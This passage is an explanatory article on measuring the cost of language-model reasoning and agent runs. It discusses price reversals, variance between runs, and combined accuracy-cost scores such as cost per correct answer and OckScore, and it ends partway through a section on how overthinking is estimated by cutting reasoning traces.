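The formula omits the work of relating each new token to the text so far, as DatologyAI acknowledges. This step, called attention, takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Think or Remember* (2026) estimates that for Qwen3.6-27B, attention overtakes all other computation at 124,000 tokens of context. At that point a token takes about twice the computation the formula implies, and the error keeps growing with longer contexts. So the formula suits short answers better than long agent runs. It's also hard to apply to the leading closed models, because their developers don't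 publish *N*.

### Turns

An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes something and may run a tool, whose output joins the task history. Because the agent usually rereads the whole history each turn, the total number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of turns, as *The Harness Effect* (2026) explains. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, an agent reads 110,000 tokens over 10 turns and 420,000 over 20. Caching cuts the price of the repeated part to about a tenth, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of turns.

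The number of turns is also unpredictable. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same task, with the same set-up, took from 7 to 18 turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole context every turn, it reads 56,000 tokens in total over 7 turns and 342,000 over 18.

Counting turns helps explain what a run cost, but it can't replace measuring the cost directly. A turn may contain a single command or 50,000 tokens of reasoning, and output still made up half the cost of the Kimi K3 runs.

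### When the cheaper model costs more

Customers often choose between models by list price, the advertised price per million tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether list price predicts what they actually pay. It ran eight reasoning models on 12 tasks, which included competition mathematics, science questions, programming and agent work. In 32% of the 336 comparisons between two models on the same task, the model with the lower list price cost more, up to 28 times as much.

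Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens.

In the first version of the study, from March 2026, the 28-fold case came from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, on which Gemini 3 Flash cost $219.50 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $7.84. But Haiku used almost no thinking tokens, so this compares a model that reasoned at length with one that hardly reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash cost about six times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason, on the same test, and that is still far from what the list prices would suggest.

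The March version also compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on a single AIME problem about a lottery. Both models solved it in much the same way and gave the correct answer, 116. GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and 562 tokens for its reply, while Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 and 586. GPT-5.2's output cost 1.43 cents at $14 per million tokens, and Gemini's cost 3.70 cents at $3 per million.

To divide such gaps among their causes, Chen and colleagues used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result among its contributors. The calculation starts with one model's figures and replaces them one at a time with the other model's, measuring the change in cost at each step. These changes depend on the order of replacement, so the rule averages them over all possible orders. For the lottery problem, where the gap has only two causes, the calculation in cents is as follows.

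| Order of swaps, from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Flash | Effect of the lower price | Effect of the longer output |
|---|---|---|
| Price first, then length | −1.13 | +3.39 |
| Length first, then price | −13.57 | +15.84 |
| Average | −7.35 | +9.62 |

The lower price saved 7.35 cents and the longer output added 9.62 cents, which leaves the actual gap of 2.27 cents. Adding a third cause, such as the number of turns, would mean averaging over the six orders in which the causes can be considered. Across the study, the largest contributors were thinking tokens and turns. One model could use ten times as many of either as another on the same query.

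A cruder test in the March version supports the same conclusion. When the team set the price of thinking tokens to zero, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs.

A fixed correction to list prices would not solve the problem, because the ranking of models by cost changes with the task. GPT-5.2 cost less than Claude Opus 4.6 on AIME ($6.19 against $9.45) but more on the factual questions of SimpleQA ($68.70 against $41.20). The study also ran each model at only one reasoning setting and analyzed cost separately from correctness, so its cost rankings don't account for whether the answers were right.

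Reversals have continued with newer models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that, without promotional pricing, Sonnet 5 costs more per task than Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic's more expensive line. Sonnet 5 generated about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor and took about three times as many turns.

### The same query, six times

Even a customer who knows the model and the task can't know the price of the next answer, because the number of thinking tokens varies between runs. Chen and colleagues sent each AIME problem to GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash six times with identical wording. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini, while the ratio for Gemini 3 Flash never exceeded two.

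The team also tried to predict the cost of a query. Its best method averaged the costs of the five most similar past queries, but its error was only 23% smaller than the error from always guessing the model's average cost. Some of the remaining error comes from the method, but no method could remove all of it, because the same query can cost different amounts on different runs.

The variation matters most to someone paying for one answer or setting a cap, because much of it cancels out over a whole benchmark. The standard deviation for one query was 29% of the mean, so the total for 30 problems of similar cost would vary by about 5% from run to run. In practice, problems differ greatly in cost, and a few expensive ones can account for most of the total.

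### What testing organisations publish

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis added cost, time and output tokens per task to its results and began to include cached input in its costs. The current version of its index, launched in October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The firm plots the index score against the average cost per task. On such a chart, the models worth considering lie along the Pareto frontier, which means that no other model is both cheaper and at least as good.

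Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's list prices are a fifth of Astra's for new input and for output, and a tenth for cached input, so prices alone could explain the saving even if both models used the same number of tokens. A day later, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

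The firm also plots scores against output tokens, which gives a different frontier. In November, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made up the cost frontier, but the only model from outside OpenAI on the token frontier was Claude Fable 5.2. Meta's models evidently reached the cost frontier because of low token prices, not because they used fewer tokens.

Output tokens and cost can also move in opposite directions between two versions of one model. When Artificial Analysis compared GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6 Sol in September, the newer version wrote 10 to 30% more output tokens but cost 31% less per task, at $0.72 against $1.05. The price of output had not changed, so the saving must have come from input, where OpenAI had increased the discount for cached tokens.

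ARC Prize has plotted score against cost for longer, and its 2025 post explained that "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." On its first puzzle set, o3 at high effort scored 60.8% for $0.50 a task, while o3-pro scored 59.3% for $4.16, about eight times as much. On the harder second set, the best system in that post scored 8.6% at $1.93 a task. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news item from early 2026, gives 77.1% at $0.96 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.2% at $3.47 for Claude Opus 4.6, so within a year the leading system scored far higher and cost about half as much per task.

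### What a cost report needs to state

Moon (2026) argues in *The Price of Thinking* that a customer buys a combination of the named model, the effort setting, the cap on output, the prompt and the prices on the day. A change in any of these can change the cost.

Effort settings don't always affect token use and cost in the way their names or documentation suggest. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash used 716 thinking tokens per call at medium effort and 417 at high. Moon gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, five times each, once with the effort set to "high" and once with no setting. Anthropic documents "high" as the default, so the two should have been equivalent. Yet calls with the explicit setting cost $0.080 each, against $0.070 without it, with no detectable difference in accuracy.

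A report on cost should also state each model's budget, such as the number of steps it was allowed. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, reports a cost per solved task of $39.54 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $17.46 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra was allowed 40 steps and Gemini 20, so the figures don't show what either would cost under the other's limit.

An average cost reported without its spread can also mislead. Moon ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of the 30 problems. The model solved them all at a mean cost of $0.22, but the median was $0.10 and the most expensive problem cost $1.99, or 31% of the total. Without that problem, the mean would have been $0.15. The total should also include the cost of wrong answers and of runs that hit the cap without answering, since the customer pays for them.

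A usable entry for one of Moon's tests could state that Claude Sonnet 5, with effort set to high and a limit of 64,000 output tokens, was called five times on each of 30 problems from AIME 2026 and answered correctly in 139 of the 150 calls. It would also state that the test was run on 18 July 2026 at that day's prices, and that the cost per call had a mean of $0.080, a median of $0.042, a 95th percentile of $0.317 and a maximum of $0.587.

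## Scores that combine correctness with cost

A full cost report, such as the entry for Claude Sonnet 5, has about a dozen figures and doesn't rank the models. Researchers who want a ranking have proposed several formulas that combine accuracy and cost into one score. The table applies the main ones to three invented models. Model A solved 80 of 100 problems using 2,000 tokens per problem, B solved 80 using 10,000, and C solved 90 using 12,000.

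| Score | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 90% | C |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.075 | A |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.025 | $0.125 | $0.133 | A |
| Net value per problem, if a correct answer is worth $0.50 | $0.38 | $0.30 | $0.33 | A |
| Net value per problem, if a correct answer is worth $5 | $3.98 | $3.90 | $4.38 | C |
| OckScore | 78.2 | 73.1 | 82.1 | C |
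| Overthinking Score (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0 | A |
| Token Economy Score, with A as the baseline | – | 0 | 1.67 | C |

No sensible score can rank B above A, because A is equally accurate at a fifth of the cost. The formulas rank A and C differently because each implies a different limit on how much extra cost C's ten additional correct answers justify.

### Correct answers per token

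Token efficiency is the simplest of these scores:

token efficiency = 1,000 × correct answers / total tokens

A solved 80 problems with 200,000 tokens, or 0.40 correct answers per thousand tokens. On similar problems, a million tokens would yield about 400 correct answers from A, 80 from B and 75 from C. The ratio strongly favours short answers. C's accuracy is only an eighth higher than A's, but it uses six times as many tokens.

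Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, pool the whole test in this way and warn against averaging per-question ratios. A model that answers one question correctly in 100 tokens and fails another after 10,000 has ratios of 10 and 0 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, which average 5. But it wrote 10,100 tokens for one correct answer, or about 0.1 per 1,000. The average is about 50 times too high because it weights both questions equally, even though the failure used nearly all the tokens.

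Token efficiency also depends heavily on the questions. When Kaiser and colleagues lengthened their puzzles from 20 statements to 250, most models' token efficiency fell by 70 to 90%. Testers can therefore compare two models' token efficiency only on the same set of questions.

### Why a model's token efficiency is low

A model can have a low token efficiency because it runs out of tokens, because it gets answers wrong or because it writes too much. Kaiser and colleagues separate these causes using data that testers already collect, even when the trace is hidden:

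token efficiency = 1,000 × completion rate × correctness given completion / average tokens

The completion rate is the share of attempts that the model finishes within its budget, and correctness given completion is the share of those finished attempts that are right. Accuracy is the product of the two, because an unfinished attempt counts as wrong.

The team ran 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, including their clothes and their last meal, then lists statements that change these details for everyone who meets certain conditions. It ends with a question about one person. Every model had a limit of 32,768 tokens for the puzzle and its response combined.

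The rankings by accuracy and by token efficiency had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-5, for instance, was more accurate than o3 (92% against 89%) but less token-efficient (0.134 against 0.153).

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Factor in o4-mini's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 75% | |
| Completion rate | 98% | 77% | 1.27 |
| Correctness given completion | 78% | 97% | 0.80 |
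| Average tokens | 6,232 | 14,416 | 2.31 |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.123 | 0.052 | 2.35 |

The three factors in the middle rows multiply to the 2.35 in the last row. The two models are almost tied on accuracy, but they fail in different ways. o4-mini nearly always finished and was wrong on about a fifth of the puzzles it finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of tokens on almost a quarter of the puzzles and was nearly always right on the rest. The difference matters to users because they can see when a run has stopped without an answer, but not when an answer is wrong.

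A larger budget might have put Gemini well ahead. Kaiser and colleagues chose the limit to suit the model with the smallest capacity, and treat low completion rates as a result of that limit rather than a fixed property of the model. But Gemini's 97% covers only the puzzles it finished, which were probably easier, so it might not have kept up that rate on the others.

### Tokens per unit of required work

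Average length is still a crude measure, because some problems take more work than others. Kaiser and colleagues therefore divide the tokens by the amount of work a problem requires and call the result overhead. In CogniLoad, the work is the number of conditions to check plus the number of changes to apply to the person the puzzle asks about. A puzzle with 20 statements of two conditions each requires 40 checks. If five statements apply to that person and each changes three details, that adds 15 changes, for a total of 55 units. A model that solves the puzzle in 1,100 tokens has an overhead of 20 tokens per unit, which is about o3's average.

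The average length then splits further:

average tokens = average work × average overhead × *κ*

The last term, *κ* (kappa), corrects for overhead that changes with the size of the problem. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on a puzzle with 50 units of work and 4,000 on one with 200 units. Its overhead is 40 tokens per unit on the small puzzle and 20 on the large one, or 30 on average. Multiplying 30 by the average work of 125 units gives 3,750 tokens, but the true average length is 3,000, so *κ* is 0.8. A value below 1 means the model writes less per unit of work on larger puzzles. On CogniLoad, *κ* was below 1 for all 25 models.

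Average overhead ranged from 13.7 to 127.0 tokens per unit, a ninefold spread, but small, weak models account for both extremes. MiMo-7B-RL had the lowest overhead and solved 6% of the puzzles, while a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters had the highest and solved 19%. Among o3, GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overhead ranged from 19.8 to 53.0, a spread of less than threefold. The gap in overhead between o4-mini (24.4) and Gemini (53.0) explains nearly all the difference in their average length.

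To find out whether these measures reflect the model or just the test, the team tested 14 open-weight models on three more benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), ProofWriter (deductions from stated rules) and ZebraLogic (logic grids). Across the six possible pairs of the four benchmarks, the median correlation between model rankings was 0.64 for token efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy. It was 0.73 for overhead when the team used the length of the most efficient model's correct answer as the measure of work. Rankings by token efficiency agreed better than rankings by accuracy in five of the six pairs.

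Wordiness therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model, perhaps more stable than its accuracy rank. But the estimates are rough because they come from only 14 models. The correlation between token efficiency on CogniLoad and on ZebraLogic could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.94. The rankings also depend on whether efficiency is measured in tokens or seconds. On GSM8K, the ranking by correct answers per second had a correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking by tokens.

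### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use money instead of tokens and ask how much a user should expect to pay for one correct answer:

cost per correct answer = cost of one attempt / probability of success

The division assumes that the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. With model A, the user always makes a first attempt, needs a second with probability 0.2, a third with probability 0.04, and so on. The expected number of attempts is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1/0.8 = 1.25, which costs $0.025 at $0.02 per attempt. The same calculation gives $0.125 for B and about $0.133 for C. This ranking matches the ranking by token efficiency only because all three models have the same price per token.

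The formula holds only if retries are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If A always solves the same 80 problems and always fails the other 20, each of the 80 costs $0.02 to solve, and the rest stay unsolved however much is spent on retries. A's total spending divided by its correct answers is still $0.025, but that isn't the cost of solving any particular problem.

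Erol and colleagues avoid this by using repeated attempts to estimate the cost for each problem separately. If a model never solves a problem, its cost for that problem is infinite. They add a human expert as a fallback and count the cost of the model or the expert, whichever is cheaper, for each problem, which keeps the total finite.

With the expert available, o3-mini reduced the expected cost of a 2024 AIME problem to $2.03, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, reduced it only to $14.01. On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per problem and o1 about $0.02, some 400 times as much. These prices are long out of date, but here too the cheapest model depends on the task. In the same study, taking a majority vote over several attempts or having the model revise its own answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra cost.

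### Why ratios favour guessing

A fourth invented model guesses, writing 50 tokens per problem and getting 30% of problems right. Its token efficiency is 6, which is 15 times A's, and its cost per correct answer is less than a fifth of a cent. It beats the other three models on both measures, although few people would want a model that is wrong so often. This happens because both measures are ratios, so a model that halves its accuracy can make up for it by halving its tokens.

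Real models show the same effect. On CogniLoad, a DeepSeek model with 58% accuracy ranked just above o4-mini on token efficiency, although o4-mini had 76% accuracy. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark now covers models from 2026, includes a more extreme case. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 got 26% of all questions right using 260 tokens on average, and 35% of the science questions right using nine. Its overall token efficiency was 1.0 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, the highest of all 37 models and settings tested. At medium effort, it got 86% right, but its token efficiency was 0.18.

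Guessing can be a reasonable strategy if a program checks each answer for free, as in programming tasks with good tests. The guesser's low cost per correct answer is then real, at least on problems where retries are independent. But when each check costs *k*, the formula becomes

cost per correct answer = (cost of one attempt + *k*) / probability of success

A becomes cheaper than the guesser once a check costs more than about 1.1 cents, and C becomes cheaper than A once a check costs more than 78 cents. If a person has to check the answers, an accurate model soon becomes the cheaper choice.

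### Value net of cost

Subtraction removes the advantage of guessing. If a correct answer is worth *v* dollars and a wrong one is worth nothing, then

net value per problem = *v* × accuracy − cost of one attempt

If a correct answer is worth *v* dollars, A is worth 0.8*v* − 0.02 and C is worth 0.9*v* − 0.12. C is worth more than A when 0.1*v* is more than $0.10, which means *v* must be more than $1. B is never worth more than A. The guesser is worth 0.3*v* − 0.0005, which is less than A when *v* is more than four cents.

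METR describes a general form of this idea, in which each agent gets the budget that makes it most valuable. For the invented models D and E, whose score curves cross at 20,000 tokens, this means choosing a budget as well as a model. If tokens cost $10 per million and each model uses its whole limit, the best choice when a correct answer is worth $1 is D with 5,000 tokens, for a net value of $0.59, compared with at most $0.49 for E. When a correct answer is worth $10, the best choice is E with 80,000 tokens, for a net value of $7.60, compared with at most $6.70 for D.

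METR also shows how to convert net value back into a score, defined as the accuracy a free model would need to be equally useful. If a correct answer is worth $5, C at $0.12 is as useful as a free model that is right 87.6% of the time, and A is as useful as one that is right 79.6% of the time.

The formula can also include the harm from a wrong answer. If that harm is *h* dollars, C beats A when *v* + *h* is more than $1. For a wrong drug dose, *h* may be thousands of dollars. Where the last few percentage points of reliability matter most, METR suggests counting "nines" of reliability, calculated as −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. Going from 90% to 99% then counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%.

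A practical weakness of net value is that someone has to supply *v*. A company that resolves customer complaints may know *v* to within a factor of two, but a tester who publishes a ranking for strangers doesn't.

### A fixed penalty for length

OckBench gets around the missing *v* by fixing a penalty in advance. Du and colleagues started with a pool of questions in mathematics, coding and science. They removed those that almost every model or almost none could solve, and kept the 200 on which token counts varied most. This makes gaps between models easy to see, but also larger than they would be on ordinary questions. Their OckScore is

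OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + average tokens / 10,000)

with accuracy in percentage points. A loses 1.8 points for its length, B loses 6.9 and C loses 7.9, so C stays in front. The guesser loses almost nothing but ends up with only 30 points.

Because the length penalty is logarithmic, each doubling of a long response lowers the score by a similar amount. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens subtracts 5.1 points, and further doublings subtract up to 6.9 each. This trade-off between accuracy and length is the same for a quiz and for a medical question. GPT-5.5 scored 82.2 at medium effort, with 86% accuracy, and 81.6 at "xhigh", with 90%. The output cost about $0.14 per question at medium and $0.40 at xhigh, so xhigh is the better choice for anyone to whom a correct answer is worth more than about $6.40, despite its lower OckScore.

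The choice of 10 as the multiplier is partly circular. Du and colleagues checked it against 22 expectations, such as a newer or larger model outranking an older or smaller one from the same family, and it satisfied 19. The score therefore can't be independent evidence that larger models reason more efficiently. Du and colleagues don't claim that 10 is economically correct, and they report that the rankings change little for multipliers between 5 and 15.

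The raw figures are more informative. Qwen3.5-9B got 21.5% of the questions right using about 116,200 tokens per question, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B got 67.5% right using about 26,200. The larger model's token efficiency was 14 times as high. Du and colleagues call this an "Overthinking Tax" and warn that small models can end up costing more to run.

The study's own prices don't support the warning for this pair. Output for the whole test cost $3.50 with the small model and $12.30 with the large one, or about 8 cents and 9 cents per correct answer. The small model's output is longer, but its low price per token makes up for that. The large model is still the better buy for most purposes because its extra accuracy pays for itself once a correct answer is worth about 10 cents.

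### Scores that depend on the comparison

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMThinkBench*, tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic mathematics, such as adding or sorting a list of numbers. Their Overthinking Score is, despite its name, better when it is higher. It combines accuracy with a measure of brevity:

brevity = 1 − (*T* − *T*ₘᵢₙ) / (*T*ₘₐₓ − *T*ₘᵢₙ)

Overthinking Score = 2 × accuracy × brevity / (accuracy + brevity)

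*T* is the model's average token count, and *T*ₘᵢₙ and *T*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest averages among the models compared. The second formula is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model scores well only if it is both accurate and brief.

A, the shortest of the three, gets a brevity of 1, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0. C's score is therefore 0, and would be 0 even if it had solved every problem. Adding a model that writes 100,000 tokens per problem raises C's brevity to 0.90 and its score to 0.899, which puts it ahead of A at 0.889. Neither A nor C has changed, so a ranking by this score can depend on which other models the tester included.

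The study's raw data are easier to interpret than its published scores. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 79% right with 379 tokens on average, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version trained to reason, got 70% right with 6,781. Long working evidently didn't help with sums this simple. In the published scores, Phi-4-mini-reasoning got 0.66 and Phi-4 got 0.59, although Phi-4 was more accurate and wrote about an eighth as much. The formula can't produce that order from these averages, so the scores must also depend on how Srivastava and colleagues grouped the tasks or the models.

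Wani and colleagues ask a narrower question in *The Reasoning Tax*, which is how much accuracy a model gains by reasoning at all. Their Token Economy Score compares a reasoning model with a baseline that doesn't reason:

Token Economy Score = accuracy gain in points / (model's tokens / baseline's tokens)

If A were the baseline, B would score 0, because it gains nothing, and C would score 10/6, or 1.67. A score above 1 counts as efficient, so a five-point gain for five times the tokens, which scores exactly 1, is at the threshold. This threshold is a convention, and the researchers invite users to set their own.

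In the team's 151 runs, reasoning was most worthwhile on AIME 2025, where each step builds on the last, and on tests of programming and instruction following. It was much less worthwhile on MMLU-Pro, probably because more thinking can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. The score can also help decide whether to raise the effort setting, with the lower setting as the baseline.

| Model and test | Change in effort | Accuracy | Score for the step |
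|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | medium to xhigh | +2.3 points | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | medium to xhigh | +1.5 points | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | high to xhigh | +0.3 points | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | high to max | −1.7 points | −0.62 |

A marginal score like this matches a real decision better than an absolute one, but anything unusual about the baseline affects it. If the baseline had reached its 80% with 200 tokens instead of A's 2,000, C's score would drop from 1.67 to 0.17. Wani and colleagues had to exclude one pair because the version of Grok without reasoning wrote 870,000 tokens, probably due to a malfunction, while the reasoning version wrote 48,000. Gemini had no version without reasoning, so they compared it with the best non-reasoning model from any developer, and the resulting score reflects other differences in ability as well as the effect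 of reasoning.

The formula also gives more wasteful models better scores when reasoning lowers accuracy. A model that loses two points while doubling its tokens scores −1, but one that loses two points while using ten times as many tokens scores −0.2.

### Speed and accuracy in psychology

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because people in experiments can answer faster by being less careful. In 1978, Townsend and Ashby proposed the inverse efficiency score, which is the average response time divided by the proportion of correct answers. Someone who averages 650 milliseconds with 5% errors scores 684, and someone who averages 640 milliseconds with 6% errors scores 681, which is slightly better. This is almost the same as cost per correct answer, measured in time, except that psychologists usually leave out the time spent on wrong answers.

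Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011), in *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, had hoped to recommend the inverse efficiency score but advised against relying on it alone, mainly because it was noisy. They used results for 38,335 words from a French study in which people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Word frequency explained 33% of the variation in response times but only 12% of the variation in inverse efficiency scores. It explained both equally well only among words that at least 90% of people got right.

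Cost per correct answer is also noisy at low accuracy. On a 30-problem test at $0.10 per attempt, a model with three correct answers costs $1.00 per correct answer, and one more lucky success lowers that to $0.75. For a model with 27 correct answers, one more lowers the cost per correct answer by less than half a cent.

Bruyer and Brysbaert also object that dividing by accuracy gives errors more and more weight as accuracy falls. The division multiplies the response time by 1.1 at 90% accuracy, 1.4 at 70% and 1.7 at 60%. This weighting suits a user who retries until a free check passes, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time costs that user twice as much as one that succeeds 20% of the time. But nothing justifies those particular weights when a researcher wants to measure ability.

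Their last objection is the most serious for reasoning models. Townsend and Ashby meant the score for cases where slower responses come with more errors, and advised against it where people gain accuracy by slowing down. Reasoning models are designed to gain accuracy this way, and the difference between A and C is an example.

Other psychologists disagree about how useful the score is. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* (Vandierendonck, 2018) analyzed 13 experiments and found that this score and two similar ones efficiently detected effects in either speed or accuracy. But in research on people's sense of approximate quantity, *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found that the score mostly tracked response time and reflected accuracy poorly.

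### When one combined score is defensible

If two models are equally accurate, every sensible score ranks the cheaper one first, so a tester can just report the cost. Cost per correct answer is a good single figure when a program checks the answers cheaply, failed attempts do no harm and the tester has measured success on each problem separately. Net value suits an organisation that knows roughly what a correct answer is worth to it, but the organisation should still look at accuracy on its own, in case it has a minimum standard that no saving can offset.

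Choosing a formula is harder for a public leaderboard, because its readers value correct answers differently and any single formula applies the same exchange rate between correctness and cost to all of them. Kaiser and colleagues recommend publishing at least accuracy, token efficiency, average length, completion rate and correctness given completion. Testers could also publish a break-even value for each pair of neighbouring models, which is the difference in cost per problem divided by the difference in accuracy. This value is $1 for A and C, and about $6.40 for GPT-5.5 at medium and xhigh effort on OckBench. Readers can then choose between two models by judging whether a correct answer is worth more or less than that to them.

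## Overthinking, or reasoning past the answer

Token efficiency and cost per correct answer count tokens that helped to find the answer the same as tokens that came afterwards. Researchers call reasoning "overthinking" when it continues after the model could already have given the correct answer. They disagree about when a model reaches that point, so their estimates of overthinking differ widely.

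### Four counts of one trace

Suppose we ask a reasoning model for the price of a $50 coat after a 20% discount and then another 10% off the reduced price. The correct answer is $36. With reasoning turned off, the model gets this right in 100 tokens. With reasoning on, it writes 1,000. A researcher cuts the longer trace at several points and, for each cut, makes the model answer immediately from the text before the cut, 16 times. These replies are called forced answers.

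| Tokens kept | What the trace has just done | Correct forced answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 9 |
| 200 | Taken 20% off $50 to get $40 | 13 |
| 400 | Taken 10% off $40 and stated $36 | 15 |
| 600 | Multiplied 50 × 0.8 × 0.9 and got $36 again | 16 |
| 800 | Raised the idea that both discounts apply to the full price, which would give $35 | 11 |
| 1,000 | Settled on $36 | 15 |

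Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, count all the text that reasoning adds as overthinking if the model can answer correctly without it, which gives 900 tokens in this example. Chen and colleagues, whose 2024 paper described the model that added 2 and 3 thirteen times, start counting after the first correct solution in the trace, which gives 600. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, start counting where the share of correct forced answers peaks, which gives 400. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) starts counting where a trial answer first matches the model's own final answer, which gives 800 if the trial answer is wrong at 0 tokens and right at 200.

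Overthinking therefore makes up from 40% to 90% of the same trace. By Chen and colleagues' standard, the second calculation, between tokens 400 and 600, is waste because $36 had already appeared in the trace. By Guan and colleagues' standard, it is useful because it raised the number of correct answers from 15 to 16, although one extra correct answer could easily be luck.

Comparing a model with its non-reasoning mode doesn't measure overthinking on questions the model can't answer without reasoning, where reasoning should help most. Matching trial answers to the final answer requires no answer key, but it can't detect when a model abandons a correct answer, because it uses the final answer as the target, whether or not it is correct.

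Zhang and colleagues also propose a definition in which overthinking begins when the gain from one more step falls below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 10 percentage points per 200 tokens, overthinking of the coat problem begins at 400 tokens, since the next 200 add only 6 points. Choosing the threshold is still a judgment, like deciding how much a correct answer is worth.

By any of these counts, models write a lot of unnecessary text. In five models on five benchmarks, 41–52% of tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one, according to *Stop When Reasoning Converges*. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the first step that contained the correct answer, which in three models typically came in the first third to half of the trace. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on simple questions and found that reasoning took five to twenty times as long, with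 little or no gain in accuracy.

The same study also found that the extra text helped more on harder problems. On the easiest school word problems, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 97% in 47 words without reasoning and 100% in 320 words with it. On the harder problems of GSM8K, it scored 75% in 118 words without reasoning and 92% in 1,022 words with it. Reasoning raised the GSM8K score by 17 points, even though Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the extra text brought no gain.

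### Thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3

Chen and colleagues' example came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. Its 901-token response contained 13 solutions, and the first, which took 39 tokens, was already correct. The team counted any passage containing an explicit answer as a solution, and used another language model to mark where each began and ended.

From such counts they calculated two scores. The first is

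outcome efficiency = average of (tokens up to the first correct solution / all tokens)

where a response with no correct solution counts as 0. For 2 plus 3 this is 39/901, or 4.3%.

A second method might deepen understanding or make the answer more reliable, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o group the solutions by strategy and credited the first solution in each group.

| Strategy | Solutions | Tokens credited |
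|---|---|---|
| Stating that 2 plus 3 is 5 | 1, 6, 11 | 39 |
| Splitting the addition into smaller steps | 2, 5 | 109 |
| Counting objects | 3, 4 | 39 |
| Checking by subtraction | 7 | 29 |
| Solving a simple equation | 8 | 29 |
| Converting to binary or Roman numerals | 9, 10 | 19 |
| Considering modular arithmetic or programming | 12, 13 | 59 |

The second score is

process efficiency = average of (tokens in solutions with a new strategy / all tokens)

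The credited tokens add up to 323, so the process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%.

The team then ran QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from primary-school arithmetic to the competition problems of MATH-500. When a model answered a question correctly, its first solution was already right more than 92% of the time. Most responses contained two to four solutions, and the models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.0 at the two hardest.

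Like other ratios, outcome efficiency can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. On MATH-500, Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason at length, had an outcome efficiency of 75.4% and QwQ had 52.3%, although QwQ solved 93% of the problems and Llama 75%. A model that writes one solution and stops has an outcome efficiency equal to its accuracy, so it loses nothing for length. The formula also gives credit for a correct solution anywhere in the response, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

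Process efficiency counts a repeated method as waste, but repeating a method may catch a mistake. When Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on responses that stopped at the first correct solution, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. Training on responses that kept a second correct solution left it at 92.8%. The difference is only nine problems out of 500, but it is a reason not to assume that everything after the first solution is useless.

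### Cutting the trace

Chen and colleagues could count only the answers that a model wrote out. Researchers find out what it would have answered at other points by stopping its reasoning trace there and making it answer.

1. The model writes its full trace and final answer.
2. The researcher splits the trace into pieces, for instance at line breaks.
3. The researcher keeps the first few pieces, starting with none at all, and deletes the rest.
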